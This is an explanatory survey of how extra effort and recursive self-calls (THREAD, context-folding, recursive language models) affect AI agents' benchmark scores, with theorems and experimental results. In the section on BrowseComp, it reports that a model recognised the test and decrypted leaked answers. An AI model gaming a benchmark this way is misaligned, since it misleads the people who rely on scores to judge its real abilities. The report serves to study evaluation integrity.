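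Like Liu and colleagues' search agents, the ordinary Qwen3 models barely adjusted to their budget. They wrote about as much with three times their usual time as with three quarters of it. Ma and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model to use a timer and finish within the limit. Given three quarters of the usual time for AIME problems, the trained model finished 53% of them on time, up from 30%, but its accuracy rose only from 27% to 33%. On an easier set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 42% to 52%.

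The trained model's average score in *Zork* rose from 2.3 to 27.5, but much of that gain may come from familiarity with the games, since all four test games were among the 16 used in training.

### More effort or a better model

BrowseComp scores have risen sharply since the budget experiments. R&D World (2026) lists single-agent results, as of June, of 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, 84.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 84.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Raising the tool-call limit tenfold had added two points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. The scaffolds and limits also differ, so better models don't explain the whole difference of roughly 75 points. But training for the task clearly matters a great deal, since OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for web research, had already reached 51.5% by the time of Liu and colleagues' paper.

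More computation still helps when scores are already high. CodingFleet lists a score of 90.1% for GPT-5.5 Pro, the version of GPT-5.5 that uses more computation on each answer. That is a gain of less than six points over GPT-5.5, but it eliminates more than a third of the errors.

BrowseComp scores may rise with longer searches partly because the agent has more chances to find leaked answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers have leaked onto the web in papers, blog posts and code repositories, and that in some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. Anthropic used a list of blocked sites when it tested Claude Opus 5 in July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has no BrowseComp section.

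Developers of the newest models offer an effort setting instead of a limit on tool calls. A model on a higher setting may think for longer, make more calls or do both, so scores at different settings don't show how much of the gain comes from extra calls. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a coding test, Claude Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort, 29.3% at the second-highest setting and 30.9% at the highest, according to Digital Applied (2026). GPT-5.5 stayed between 5% and 6% at every setting. Extra effort seems to help most on problems that are hard for the model but that it can still solve.

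On professional work the gains are smaller. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) includes scores and costs for two recent models on tests of business operations (EnterpriseOps-Gym), legal work (Harvey LAB), and finance and law (PRBench):

| Test | Model | Lowest effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Claude Opus 5.5 | 29.1% for $0.07 | 35.8% for $0.39 |
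| EnterpriseOps-Gym | GPT-6.2 Sol | 16.9% for $0.03 | 22.0% for $0.06 |
| Harvey LAB | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.3% for $2.35 | 18.5% for $6.40 |
| Harvey LAB | GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.0% for $0.33 | 7.7% for $1.29 |
| PRBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.1% for $0.13 | 55.4% for $0.52 |
| PRBench | GPT-6.2 Sol | 37.0% for $0.02 | 40.2% for $0.06 |

The highest setting cost two to five times as much as the lowest and scored two to seven points higher. Several of these differences are within the margin of error. Noeri sells specialised models that compete with these two, so it has a reason to make their extra effort look like poor value. Still, all the curves rise, and their shallow slope is consistent with the other evidence.

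Replacing the model often improves results more than raising the effort level. According to claudefa.st, Claude Fable 5.1 at its lowest effort scored higher than Claude Fable 5 at its highest on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the models of late 2026 scored higher on the same test, with 74.6% for Fable 5.2, 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 64.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 52.6% for Fable 5.1.

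Running such a model at maximum effort is slow and expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks it first of 74 models on a combined index of tests, where each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 on average. The model processed about 100 input tokens for every output token, roughly as expected of an agent that reprocesses its history at each step.

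Training can also make a small model better at searching, at little cost per question. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter research agent on simulated collections of web pages. Its accuracy on the live web rose from 27.5% to 38.2%, and it outperformed specialised search agents nearly ten times its size.

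## How does a model call itself?

A model calls itself by writing a request that the scaffold turns into a new model call. In most systems with subagents, the model writes out each instruction itself. In a recursive language model, it writes a program that builds the instructions and makes the calls.

### Delegation in words

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) reduces delegation in words to two operations, call and return. The scaffold keeps a stack of contexts, and the model can read only the top one. When the model writes a call, the scaffold pauses the current context and puts a new one on top that contains only the question in the call. The model works there until it writes a return with an answer. The scaffold then discards the top context and appends the answer to the one below, where the model continues. If the model makes another call before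 returning, the scaffold adds another context to the stack. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same arrangement and refers to each context as a frame.

Suppose a user asks which novel won a certain prize in the year that *Sebring* came out. The model calls itself to find the release year, and the new context returns "2016" after several searches. The original context contains none of those searches. In the most basic version, it doesn't contain the call either, so the model reads "2016" without the question it answers. Yang and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the question in the caller's context. In another variant, every new context begins with the user's original prompt. That would have made it clear to the earlier subagent that *The Night We Met* was a book, but repeating the prompt takes up space in every context.

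*THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan et al., 2024) builds a system of this kind with prompting alone. In one test, the model controls a simulated household through text, and a typical task is to clean a bowl and put it on the countertop. The main thread writes a line about finding a bowl and ends it with an arrow, which pauses the thread. The scaffold then starts a child thread, whose prompt is the worked examples that every thread receives, followed by that line. The child can start its own children to check different places. When it finishes, the scaffold copies only the text that the child explicitly printed into the main thread. The main thread can then wash the bowl, or start another search if the child found nothing.

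The model infers from the examples when a thread should start a child, as no rule in the program determines this. It also has to work out what to do when a child returns something unexpected, because Schroeder and colleagues wrote no separate error handling. A thread can store information, such as the list of features a shopper wants, in a variable and mention the variable in its request. The scaffold then fills in the list for the child.

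Context-folding, which Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, introduced a year later, gives the model two tools. The "branch" tool takes a short description of a subtask and a detailed instruction. The "return" tool takes a message about the outcome and closes the branch. Let $a_i$ be what the model writes at step $i$ and $o_i$ what it gets back. If $a_2$ opens a branch and $a_4$ closes it, the scaffold folds the history like this:

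$$(a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, a_3, o_3, a_4, o_4) \;\to\; (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_4)$$

The main thread keeps the instruction in $a_2$ and the message in $o_4$, and everything in between disappears.

A branch can read everything in the main thread up to the point where it opened, so its instruction can be brief without leaving out anything important. The scaffold can also reuse the stored computation for the shared text. But a long main thread leaves less room for each branch. Branches also run one at a time and can't open branches of their own, a restriction that Sun and colleagues added to keep the structure simple.

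Rewarding only correct final answers did not teach the model to use the tools well. It did long searches in the main thread, or finished a subtask and carried on with the next one in the same branch. Training therefore also penalized text in the main thread once that thread had filled half the context limit, except in steps that opened a branch. A smaller penalty applied when GPT-5-nano judged that a branch had gone beyond its instruction.

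### The prompt as a variable

None of this helps much when the prompt itself is too long. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion can't make a context shorter than the text that a call has to read, and in an ordinary scaffold the top-level call has to read the entire prompt. The RLM of Zhang and colleagues avoids this by keeping the prompt in a Python session. Their Algorithm 1, in slightly plainer notation, is

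```
session = start Python with the variable prompt = P
add to session a function that makes sub-calls
history = [short description of session]
repeat:
    code = model(history)
    printed = run code in session
    history = history + code + short description of printed
    if the variable Final is set:
        return Final
```

For example, a user might have a catalogue of 1,000 books that gives each book's title, year and description but not its genre, and want a list of every pair of books that share both a genre and a year.

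The first line stores the catalogue and the request as a single string. The session keeps its variables for the whole run.

The second line adds a function that takes a piece of text and returns an answer. In the general definition, this function starts another RLM, which runs the same eight or nine lines on the new text.

The third line creates a description of the prompt, which is all the model reads at the start. It contains the prompt's length, its opening characters and instructions for reading other parts, and it is the same size whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or ten million. If the user's request comes at the end of the prompt, the model won't see it until it reads that part. *Using the RLM Client*, the researchers' guide to their software, describes how programmers can avoid this by passing a short question separately, which the top-level model can read directly.

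Then the loop begins. The model reads the history and writes code, often to print the first few entries and see how they are formatted. The scaffold runs the code and collects the output. The next line adds the code to the history, along with the length of the output but only the beginning of its text. Without this restriction, the model could fill its context window by printing the whole catalogue. If each step adds $c$ tokens to a window of $K$ tokens, the model has at most $K/c$ steps. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and 3,000 tokens per step, that is about 90 steps, each of which can start any number of sub-calls.

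The loop ends when the code assigns a value to the variable `Final`. The scaffold then returns that value to the user, and the model may never have read it in full.

### What is wrong with the usual scaffold

Zhang and colleagues compare this with a second, similar-looking algorithm, which also runs a model in a loop and can execute code and call another model. They identify three flaws in the second algorithm.

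One flaw is that the scaffold puts the prompt in the model's context, so the input can't be longer than the context window. Once the window fills up, the scaffold has to use compaction. A search tool doesn't solve this because it helps with outside documents, not with the user's own input.

The usual scaffold also requires the model to write out its final answer token by token. This works for a release year, but the list of matching books could run to thousands of pairs, and an answer written this way can't be longer than the model's context window. A program can instead build a list of any length in a variable.

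The remaining flaw, which Zhang and colleagues consider perhaps the most important, is that code in the usual scaffold can't call subagents, because running code and calling a subagent are separate actions. To have ten subagents label a hundred books each, the model must write ten requests and copy the entries into them, unless the subagents can read the catalogue themselves. An RLM can do the same with a loop of three or four lines, even for ten thousand batches. The notes to the researchers' published code, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, argue more generally that tools and subagents should be functions in code instead of the usual requests in JSON, a structured text format.

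These flaws don't always occur together. One agent that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison could make sub-calls from code but still had the prompt in its context. They also tested two coding agents with the prompt in a file, which removes the first flaw without any recursion. A coding agent that can run its own programs could presumably also call a model from a script, which would make it much like an RLM. The argument is therefore against one way of connecting the parts, and it applies less to today's coding agents than to a chatbot with a fixed set of tools.

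The published RLM doesn't fully enforce its design. The model can end the run by naming a variable that holds the answer or by writing the answer out, and it sometimes confuses the two. To train a smaller model, Zhang and colleagues collected runs from Qwen3-Coder, a large open model. Qwen3-Coder misused the written form in 16% of steps and the variable form in 13%, and the researchers corrected these mistakes with a program before training.

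### A thousand entries and half a million pairs

The 1,000 books form

$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

pairs. One could have a model compare every pair, but it is far cheaper to have the model label each book once and leave the comparison to ordinary code. After splitting the catalogue into a list of entries and a list of years, an RLM might write

```
labels = []
for i in range(0, 1000, 100):
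    batch = "\n".join(entries[i:i+100])
    answer = llm_query("Give each book's genre, one per line:\n" + batch)
    labels += answer.split("\n")

Final = []
for i in range(1000):
    for j in range(i + 1, 1000):
        if labels[i] == labels[j] and years[i] == years[j]:
            Final.append((i, j))
```

The function `llm_query` makes a sub-call. The first loop makes ten calls with a hundred books in each. The second loop makes all 499,500 comparisons, but each one only checks whether two labels and two years are equal, so Python finishes in well under a second.

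If each entry has 50 tokens, the ten calls together read about 50,000 tokens of the catalogue. With one call per pair, the calls would read nearly 50 million, since every book appears in 999 pairs. Running those calls one after another, at one second each, would take almost six days.

A single call could label all 1,000 books, since 50,000 tokens fit easily in a modern context window. Smaller batches reduce the risk of context rot, while one call per book would repeat the instruction a thousand times. If a sub-call skips one book in a batch and returns 99 genres, every later label moves up one place and is matched to the wrong book. Asking for the entry's number next to each genre would prevent this.

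The method works because the answer depends only on each book's genre and year. If the user had asked for pairs of books that tell essentially the same story, no simple label would be enough, and a model would have to compare the descriptions. Code could still reduce the number of calls by pairing only books of the same genre. With ten genres of 100 books each, this would take 49,500 calls, about a tenth of the number needed to compare every pair.

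Zhang and colleagues recorded Qwen3-Coder using almost the same method on a real test. The input was 787 general-knowledge questions, each with the ID of the user who asked it. The task was to list all pairs of users who had each asked at least one question about either an abstract concept or an abbreviation. The model labelled the questions in batches of 100 lines, which took eight calls, and then used code to group the labels by user. It found 131 users who met the criterion, which makes 8,515 pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe the processing this task requires as quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of the number of entries. In this run, the quadratic part was a double loop in Python, and the amount the model read grew only in proportion to the input.

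The run still failed. After the complete list was stored in a variable, the model went back to check it and generated it again, five times in all. It finally ignored the variable and wrote its own answer, which was wrong.

An RLM can answer a question without reading the whole input. In another recorded run, GPT-5 had 1,000 documents, about 8.3 million tokens, and a question about the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. It guessed the stew and the region, wrote code to search the documents for those words, and found a promising article. One sub-call on that article produced a name, and two more confirmed it. The run cost eight cents. This approach works well when the model can guess the right keywords, but it could miss an article that uses different ones.

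### How calls multiply

The ten labelling calls are all one level below the model that made them. With deeper recursion, each sub-call can make sub-calls, and the total grows much faster. If every call starts $b$ others, down to $d$ levels below the first, the number of calls is

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1} - 1}{b - 1}$$

If each call makes five more, down to three levels below the first call, the total is $1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156$ calls. If each made a hundred more, the total would be 1,010,101.

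For an RLM, 156 is an underestimate, because only the 125 calls at the bottom are plain model calls. The other 31 are RLMs, each with its own Python session, and each step of an RLM's loop is a separate model call. If each RLM takes six steps, the total is $31 \times 6 + 125 = 311$.

Most RLMs don't recurse like this. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, an RLM with depth 0 can run code but can't call a model, and one with depth 1 can call a model but not another RLM. A sub-call can have a Python session and make calls of its own only at depth 2 or more. Depth 1 is the default, so the standard RLM recurses only one level. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduced the experiments with other models, also describes depth 1 as the default and adds a test at depth 2. In the original experiments with GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues sent the sub-calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini to save money,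 so the model wasn't calling itself. They justify the name "recursive language model" on the grounds that the whole system takes in and returns text, as a language model does, and relies on calls to language models inside.

### What each call can see

Each design hides a different part of the work from the model that delegates it.

| Design | What the new call reads | What the caller reads afterwards | Levels of sub-calls |
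|---|---|---|---|
| THREAD | Worked examples and the caller's last line | The text that the child prints | No limit in the algorithm |
| Context-folding | The main thread so far and an instruction | The message that closes the branch | One |
| RLM | The text that the code passes to it | Whatever the code prints from the answer | One by default |

The caller and its sub-calls share the least information in the RLM. In the catalogue example, the ten answers go straight into a Python list, and the genres needn't enter the context of the model that wrote the loop. This keeps that context small, but the model won't detect strange labels unless it prints some of them. Each sub-call has just as little information about the caller, since it receives only a hundred books and an instruction.

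In all three designs, the model decides how to divide the task, but people influence the decision. They do so through worked examples in THREAD, training in context-folding, and a prompt in the RLM. The RLM's prompt suggests strategies, such as cutting the text into pieces and running a sub-call with the same question on each one. Zhang and colleagues varied the examples in this prompt on a test where nearly every line matters. Including examples greatly improved both the model's first attempt at dividing the task and its final score, even when the examples were unrelated to the task.

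For a set of long reasoning problems, they also wrote a detailed procedure. A sub-call first turns the problem into a list of smaller questions and records which ones depend on which. The top-level model then sends out all the questions whose inputs it already has, checks the answers, inserts them into the questions that need them, and repeats. This handles dependent steps, like the release year and the prize, without the model having to invent a method, but it means that people chose the general plan.

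### What stops the calls

In an RLM that allows more than one level of recursion, the model can use `llm_query` to make a plain call or `rlm_query` to start another RLM for a harder subtask. The programmer sets the maximum depth. At that depth, `rlm_query` silently makes a plain call instead of failing.

A depth limit does little to control the number of calls, because a single loop can make thousands of them at the first level. Qwen3-Coder tended to do this. On one simple counting task, it wrote a function that called a model separately for every line, while GPT-5 typically made around ten calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's prompt, with advice to put about 200,000 characters in each call. The warning doesn't enforce a limit, and they leave firmer safeguards against runaway costs to future work.

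DSPy's *RLM*, the guide to a separate implementation in a programming library, describes a firm default limit of 50 sub-calls per run. Each prompt in a batch counts as one call. If the model tries to make more, it gets an error message and can finish the work in ordinary code. The ten labelling calls would fit within this limit, but a loop over every pair would stop after the first 50.

A run can also end when the model uses up its steps. The researchers' own software allows 30 by default, then asks the model for a final answer. DSPy allows 20, then a separate model call reads the history and writes the best answer it can. The researchers' software can also limit the money, tokens and time spent on a whole run, but only if the programmer sets those limits.

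How long a run takes depends largely on whether its calls run in parallel. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs one after another, which made some runs very slow. At ten seconds per call, the tree of 156 calls would take 26 minutes if run one after another. If all the calls at each level ran at once, the four levels could take as little as 40 seconds. DSPy runs up to eight sub-calls at a time, so it would label the catalogue's ten batches in two rounds, eight and then two. If one call fails, the others continue, and an error message takes the place of the missing answer. Code that doesn't check for errors would treat that message as a genre.

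## What can recursion compute that one long chain of thought cannot?

With an unlimited context window, recursion could compute nothing that one long chain of thought cannot, because a long enough chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. Recursion reduces how much text the model has to read at once. Yang and colleagues, whose call and return operations appeared in the previous section, proved how large this reduction can be.

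They measure space in two ways. Global space is the total number of tokens in the stack, including paused contexts. Local space is the length of the longest single context. A stack with contexts of 400, 300 and 100 tokens has a global space of 800 and a local space of 400. Only the local space has to fit in the context window, because the scaffold can store paused contexts elsewhere.

### A search with three unknowns

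One of the puzzles in the paper asks whether a group of scientists can decide who joins a project without breaking any of five conditions. Only three of the scientists matter:

1. Alice joins or Carol stays out.
2. Alice stays out or Carol joins.
3. At least one of Alice and Carol joins.
4. At least one of Alice and Carol stays out.
5. At least one of Carol and Eve stays out.

This is a small case of Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A recursive model can solve it by backtracking: trying one value and, if that fails, going back to try the other.

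The model can't deduce anything at first, so it calls itself with a new context containing the puzzle and the assumption that Alice joins. Condition 2 now requires Carol to join, so the model makes another call that assumes both Alice and Carol join. This violates condition 4, and the call returns "no". The calling context receives only that word. Condition 2 also rules out leaving Carol out, so this context returns "no" too.

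Back in the first context, the model calls itself with the assumption that Alice stays out. Condition 1 then keeps Carol out, while condition 3 requires her to join, so this call also returns "no". Both choices for Alice have failed, so the model concludes that the puzzle has no solution without having considered Eve.

The stack never held more than three contexts. With 30 unknowns, the search might have to try $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. The stack would still need at most 31 contexts, each containing the puzzle and up to 30 assumptions. A chain of thought that kept every failed attempt could run to billions of tokens.

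However, a model that summarises its own context could also do this search. It could test one combination, delete the working, and keep only a note of which combination comes next. The SAT example therefore shows that recursion has an advantage over a plain chain of thought, but not over summarising.

### What fits in a small context

The main theorems compare these methods with the same local space, $S$, which must be at least as long as the input. "Of order $S$" means up to some constant multiple of $S$.

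| Method | Problems it can solve with local space of order $S$ |
|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | Those that take about $S$ steps, and none that take much more than $S^2$ |
| Summarising, or recursion to a fixed depth | Those that need memory of order $S$, even if they take far more steps |
| Recursion to unlimited depth | Those that take a number of steps exponential in $S$ |

A plain chain of thought keeps every step in its context, so it would need an exponentially longer context to solve everything in the last row.

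Recursion to a fixed depth is no better than summarising because it can't store much more. If a scaffold allows three contexts of $S$ tokens each, the stack holds at most $3S$ tokens, and a single context three times as long could hold the same information. Recursion can also imitate summarising with just one level of calls. A subagent works until its context is nearly full and returns a summary, and the scaffold starts a new subagent from that summary.

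With unlimited depth, the stack can hold exponentially many contexts. Deep recursion can do everything that summarising can, because a computation with limited memory must either finish within an exponential number of steps or repeat itself forever. Whether it can do more depends on a conjecture that some problems solvable in exponential time need more than polynomial memory. Yang and colleagues call this conjecture widely believed, but they present the advantage over summarising as proved in their abstract. The advantage over a plain chain of thought doesn't depend on the conjecture.

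They also conclude that systems with a single level of calls, including context-folding and the usual RLM, are no more powerful than summarising. This seems to underrate the RLM, because the theorem counts everything the scaffold stores for a call, and an RLM's Python variables can hold far more than the model's context window.

A more elaborate scaffold, with several models, tools and complicated rules, doesn't raise the limit unless one of the tools can itself solve harder problems. If each call stores at most $L$ symbols, it can receive only exponentially many different questions, and an ordinary program could list them all and fill in the answers in exponential time. Simple call and return can already solve anything such a program can, so a more elaborate scaffold can reduce the local space needed by at most a constant factor.

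### How the proof works

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. After $T$ steps, it may have written on up to $T$ cells. The obvious way to simulate it is to store the tape, which could be far too long for the context.

Yang and colleagues avoid storing the tape by having the model recompute any part of it on request. A call might ask which symbol is in cell $p$ after $t$ steps. If the head was somewhere else at step $t-1$, the cell hasn't changed:

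$$\text{cell}(t, p) = \text{cell}(t-1, p)$$

If the head was at $p$, the answer is the symbol it wrote there. To find out where the head was and what it wrote, the model makes further calls about time $t-1$. These lead to calls about time $t-2$, and so on back to time 0, when the tape contains only the input.

Each context needs the input, the numbers $t$ and $p$, and a few short answers. For an input of length $n$, its length is

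$$n + O(\log T)$$

where $O(\log T)$ means at most a constant multiple of the number of digits in $T$. Writing down a step number takes about 20 binary digits for a computation of a million steps and 30 for a billion. Doubling the length of the computation adds just one digit, which is where the exponential saving comes from.

The saving in context requires a deep stack and much more computation. A question about step one billion leads back to step 0, so the stack may need around a billion contexts. The number of calls grows even faster, because each question leads to several questions about the previous step, many of them repeats. Yang and colleagues derive a bound that grows as $4^t$, which is about a trillion for only 20 steps. When $T$ is exponential in $S$, the total work is doubly exponential in $S$.

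Storing each answer when it is first computed would bring the total back down to exponential in $S$, but the basic recursive model has no such store. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) illustrates why stored results help with the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. Given the zeroth and first, a model that computed the thirtieth by plain recursion would make 2,692,537 calls to find 31 Fibonacci numbers. For tasks with $N$ parts that depend on one another, Viriyasuthee shows that retrieving earlier results can reduce the computation from exponential in $N$ to not much more than $N^2$.

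Some repetition is unavoidable if storage is too small. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analysed a task with two chains of $n$ steps, in which the second chain uses the results of the first in a scrambled order. If the context and the external store together have room for $k$ results, and each model call does one step, the minimum number of calls is proportional to

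$$\frac{n^2}{k} + n$$

Doubling a long task roughly quadruples the calls if $k$ is fixed, but only doubles them if $k$ grows with the task. This formula doesn't apply to a model that can do many steps in one call. In the same paper, though, GPT-6 Astra got 65 of 70 chains of mathematics problems right in a single call, and all 70 when it worked step by step with a check after each step.

The assumption that the context is at least as long as the input matters. Viriyasuthee studied contexts of a fixed size, which inputs can outgrow, and found that delegation without retrieval is then no more powerful than a pushdown automaton, a machine whose only unlimited memory is a stack. Such a machine can check that brackets match, but it can't check that a string is a run of a's followed by equally long runs of b's and c's. Real context windows also have a fixed size, so the theorems of Yang and colleagues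 describe how the necessary context grows with the problem. They don't show that any particular model has unlimited power.

These results also do not show that a trained model would use recursion reliably. The proof constructs a suitable transformer by hand, with exact arithmetic and an idealised form of attention restricted to the highest-scoring positions. Training might never produce those weights, and a real model would have to make an enormous number of calls without a serious mistake.

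### Tests on logic puzzles and Go

Yang and colleagues trained two small models to see how well recursion can be learned. For SAT, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, on recorded backtracking searches for puzzles like the one about Alice and Carol. The training puzzles had at most 30 conditions and 15 unknowns, and the hard test puzzles had 31 to 50 conditions.

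| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model, 3 billion parameters | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-14B | 84.3% | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 52.9% |

Each answer is yes or no, so guessing would score 50%. The 64% score on the hard puzzles is based on 100 of them and could easily be off by nine points, but it is probably better than chance.

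The table gives little evidence about recursion itself, because the other models were only prompted and their scores come from an earlier paper. A fairer comparison would have been with the same small model trained on the same searches written out as one chain of thought. Yang and colleagues call the other models frontier systems in the abstract on their conference page, but by late 2026 those models were all old, and any model with a code interpreter could run an ordinary SAT solver instead.

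The Go experiment has the control that the SAT experiment lacks. The model had to decide whether the player to move on a four-by-four board could force a win. The researchers chose Go because, on boards of any size, it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so it should require deep recursion if the conjecture is true. They trained a tiny model (3.2 million parameters) from scratch on 80,000 positions, and wrote an exact solver's proof for each position in three formats. The first was a single chain of thought. The second, PENCIL, also used a single context but erased each finished part of the proof and kept its result, much like summarising. The third was recursive.

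| Format | Exact proof, similar positions | Exact proof, longer searches | Valid proof and right answer | Longest context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.4% | 1.0% | 81.6% | 16,356 tokens |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% | 90.6% | 595 tokens |
| Recursive | 91.8% | 38.5% | 96.9% | 54 tokens |

For the first two columns of scores, the model had to reproduce the solver's proof exactly, token for token. For the third, a different proof also counted if every move was legal and the reasoning held. All three formats gave the right final answer at least 96% of the time on similar positions, but a model can guess a win or a loss without a sound proof.

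The longer searches averaged 316 recursive contexts. If mistakes were independent and equally likely in each context, a score of 38.5% would mean the model handled about 99.7% of contexts correctly. It still made a mistake in most of the searches. Recursion also used more tokens in total, averaging 9,876 per search against 6,956 for the chain of thought, although the model never had to read more than a small part of them at once.

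A four-by-four board is too small to test the theorems, since even the longest proof, at about 16,000 tokens, would fit in a modern context window. The chain of thought did worse even though it had all the information it needed, so context limits can't explain the gap. The recursive format must have made the task easier to learn.

### Why hiding text can help a model learn

Yang, Srebro and Li investigated this with David McAllester in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, published in September 2026. They trained models with about 10.7 million parameters to evaluate expressions such as

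$$\text{add}(\text{square}(\text{double}(2)),\ 1)$$

keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Some of the functions call themselves, so a short expression can lead to a long calculation. One model learned from the complete written calculation as a single chain of thought. The other learned from the same calculations one context at a time, without seeing the text of finished or waiting calls.

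On new expressions similar to the training examples, the recursive model learned from fewer examples, but the chain-of-thought model caught up. The difference appeared when the calculations became longer than the training limit of 595 tokens:

| Length of calculation | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
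| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a single-digit answer would be right about 10% of the time. The recursive model's score declined at the end partly because some individual contexts were longer than any in training. Excluding those cases, it scored 85.0% in the last row.

The researchers suspected that the chain-of-thought model had learned shortcuts, so they planted some. In one experiment, a long calculation produced a digit $z$, and the full expression was

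$$\text{add}(\text{square}(\text{square}(z)),\ y)$$

During training, they chose $y$ so that the answer always equalled $z$. If $z$ is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which becomes 1, and adding a $y$ of 2 brings the answer back to 3. A model that sees the whole calculation can copy $z$. When the recursive model does the addition, it sees only the 1 and the 2. It can't work backwards from the 1 to $z$, because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all become 1 when squared twice.

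The test then used other values of $y$. If $y$ is 5, the correct answer is 6, but copying still gives 3. The chain-of-thought model got 7.0% right and gave the copied digit 92.7% of the time, while the recursive model got 87.3% right. In six such experiments, the chain-of-thought model scored at most 14.7% and the recursive model at least 86.0%.

The theory behind these results assumes that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits its training examples. If the rule takes $K$ bits to describe and there are $m$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error rate on similar examples is at most

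$$\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

A rule of 1,000 bits learned from 100,000 examples would have an error rate below 1%, with 99% confidence. A transformer that reads the whole chain of thought can identify the text that belongs to the current context and ignore the rest. This lengthens its rule by only a constant factor, so the two methods have similar guarantees on familiar problems.

On unfamiliar problems, the preference for short rules can cause errors. If the chain-of-thought learner finds a rule shorter than any that works from the current context alone, that rule must depend on text outside the context. The chain-of-thought model therefore solves at least one subproblem correctly inside a training example but gets it wrong when it appears by itself. A recursive model can't make this kind of mistake, because it reads the same text in both cases. It will correctly solve any new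 problem made up entirely of contexts that it learned to handle in training, but the theorem doesn't cover new kinds of subproblem.

Real training doesn't search for the shortest rule, although it tends to favour simple ones. The experiments used tiny models and a single artificial task, so they don't show how much a large pretrained model would benefit. Recursion also hides only the shortcuts that lie outside the current context. When the researchers tried a version in which the visible numbers revealed $z$, the recursive model could learn the shortcut too, and they left that version out of the six.

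Yang, Li and colleagues suggest in *How Recursive Language Models Generalize* that reliable agents may need similar restrictions on what they read. This also assumes that each subproblem contains everything needed to solve it, which is true of an arithmetic expression but was not true of the earlier instruction to look up *The Night We Met*.

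## What have recursive calls gained in tests, and does greater depth help?

The Go and arithmetic experiments used tiny models on artificial problems. Zhang and colleagues put two large existing models, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, into their RLM scaffold and tested them on inputs of up to 11 million tokens. With one level of sub-calls, both models improved on all four of the main tests. But much of the gain remained without sub-calls, and deeper recursion helped on some tests and hurt on others.

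### Four tests with long inputs

BrowseComp-Plus is a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. Zhang and colleagues used 150 of its questions and supplied 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens) with each, always including the several documents needed for the answer. CodeQA has 50 multiple-choice questions about software projects of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.

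In the other two tests, the answers depend on almost every line of the input. Each of the 50 OOLONG tasks contains a list of general-knowledge questions that is about 131,000 tokens long. A typical task is to determine whether more of the questions ask for a number or for an abstract concept. The list doesn't give these categories, so the model has to classify each question itself. If the correct answer is a count, a response that is off by $k$ earns $0.75^k$ of a point. Each of the 20 OOLONG-Pairs tasks has a list of 32,000 tokens, in which the model has to find every pair of users who meet some condition. The failed run with 8,515 pairs, described earlier, was an attempt at one of these tasks.

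The score for OOLONG-Pairs is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the listed pairs that are correct and $R$ is the share of the correct pairs that the model listed. A model that found 100 of the 8,515 pairs and then stopped would score only 2.3%, even if all 100 were correct.

In this table, "plain" means the model read the prompt in its context, with no scaffold. OpenCode, a coding agent, read the prompt from a file. All scores are percentages.

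| Test | Model | Plain | OpenCode | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-Coder | 0.0 | 58.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| CodeQA | GPT-5 | 24.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| CodeQA | Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 40.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
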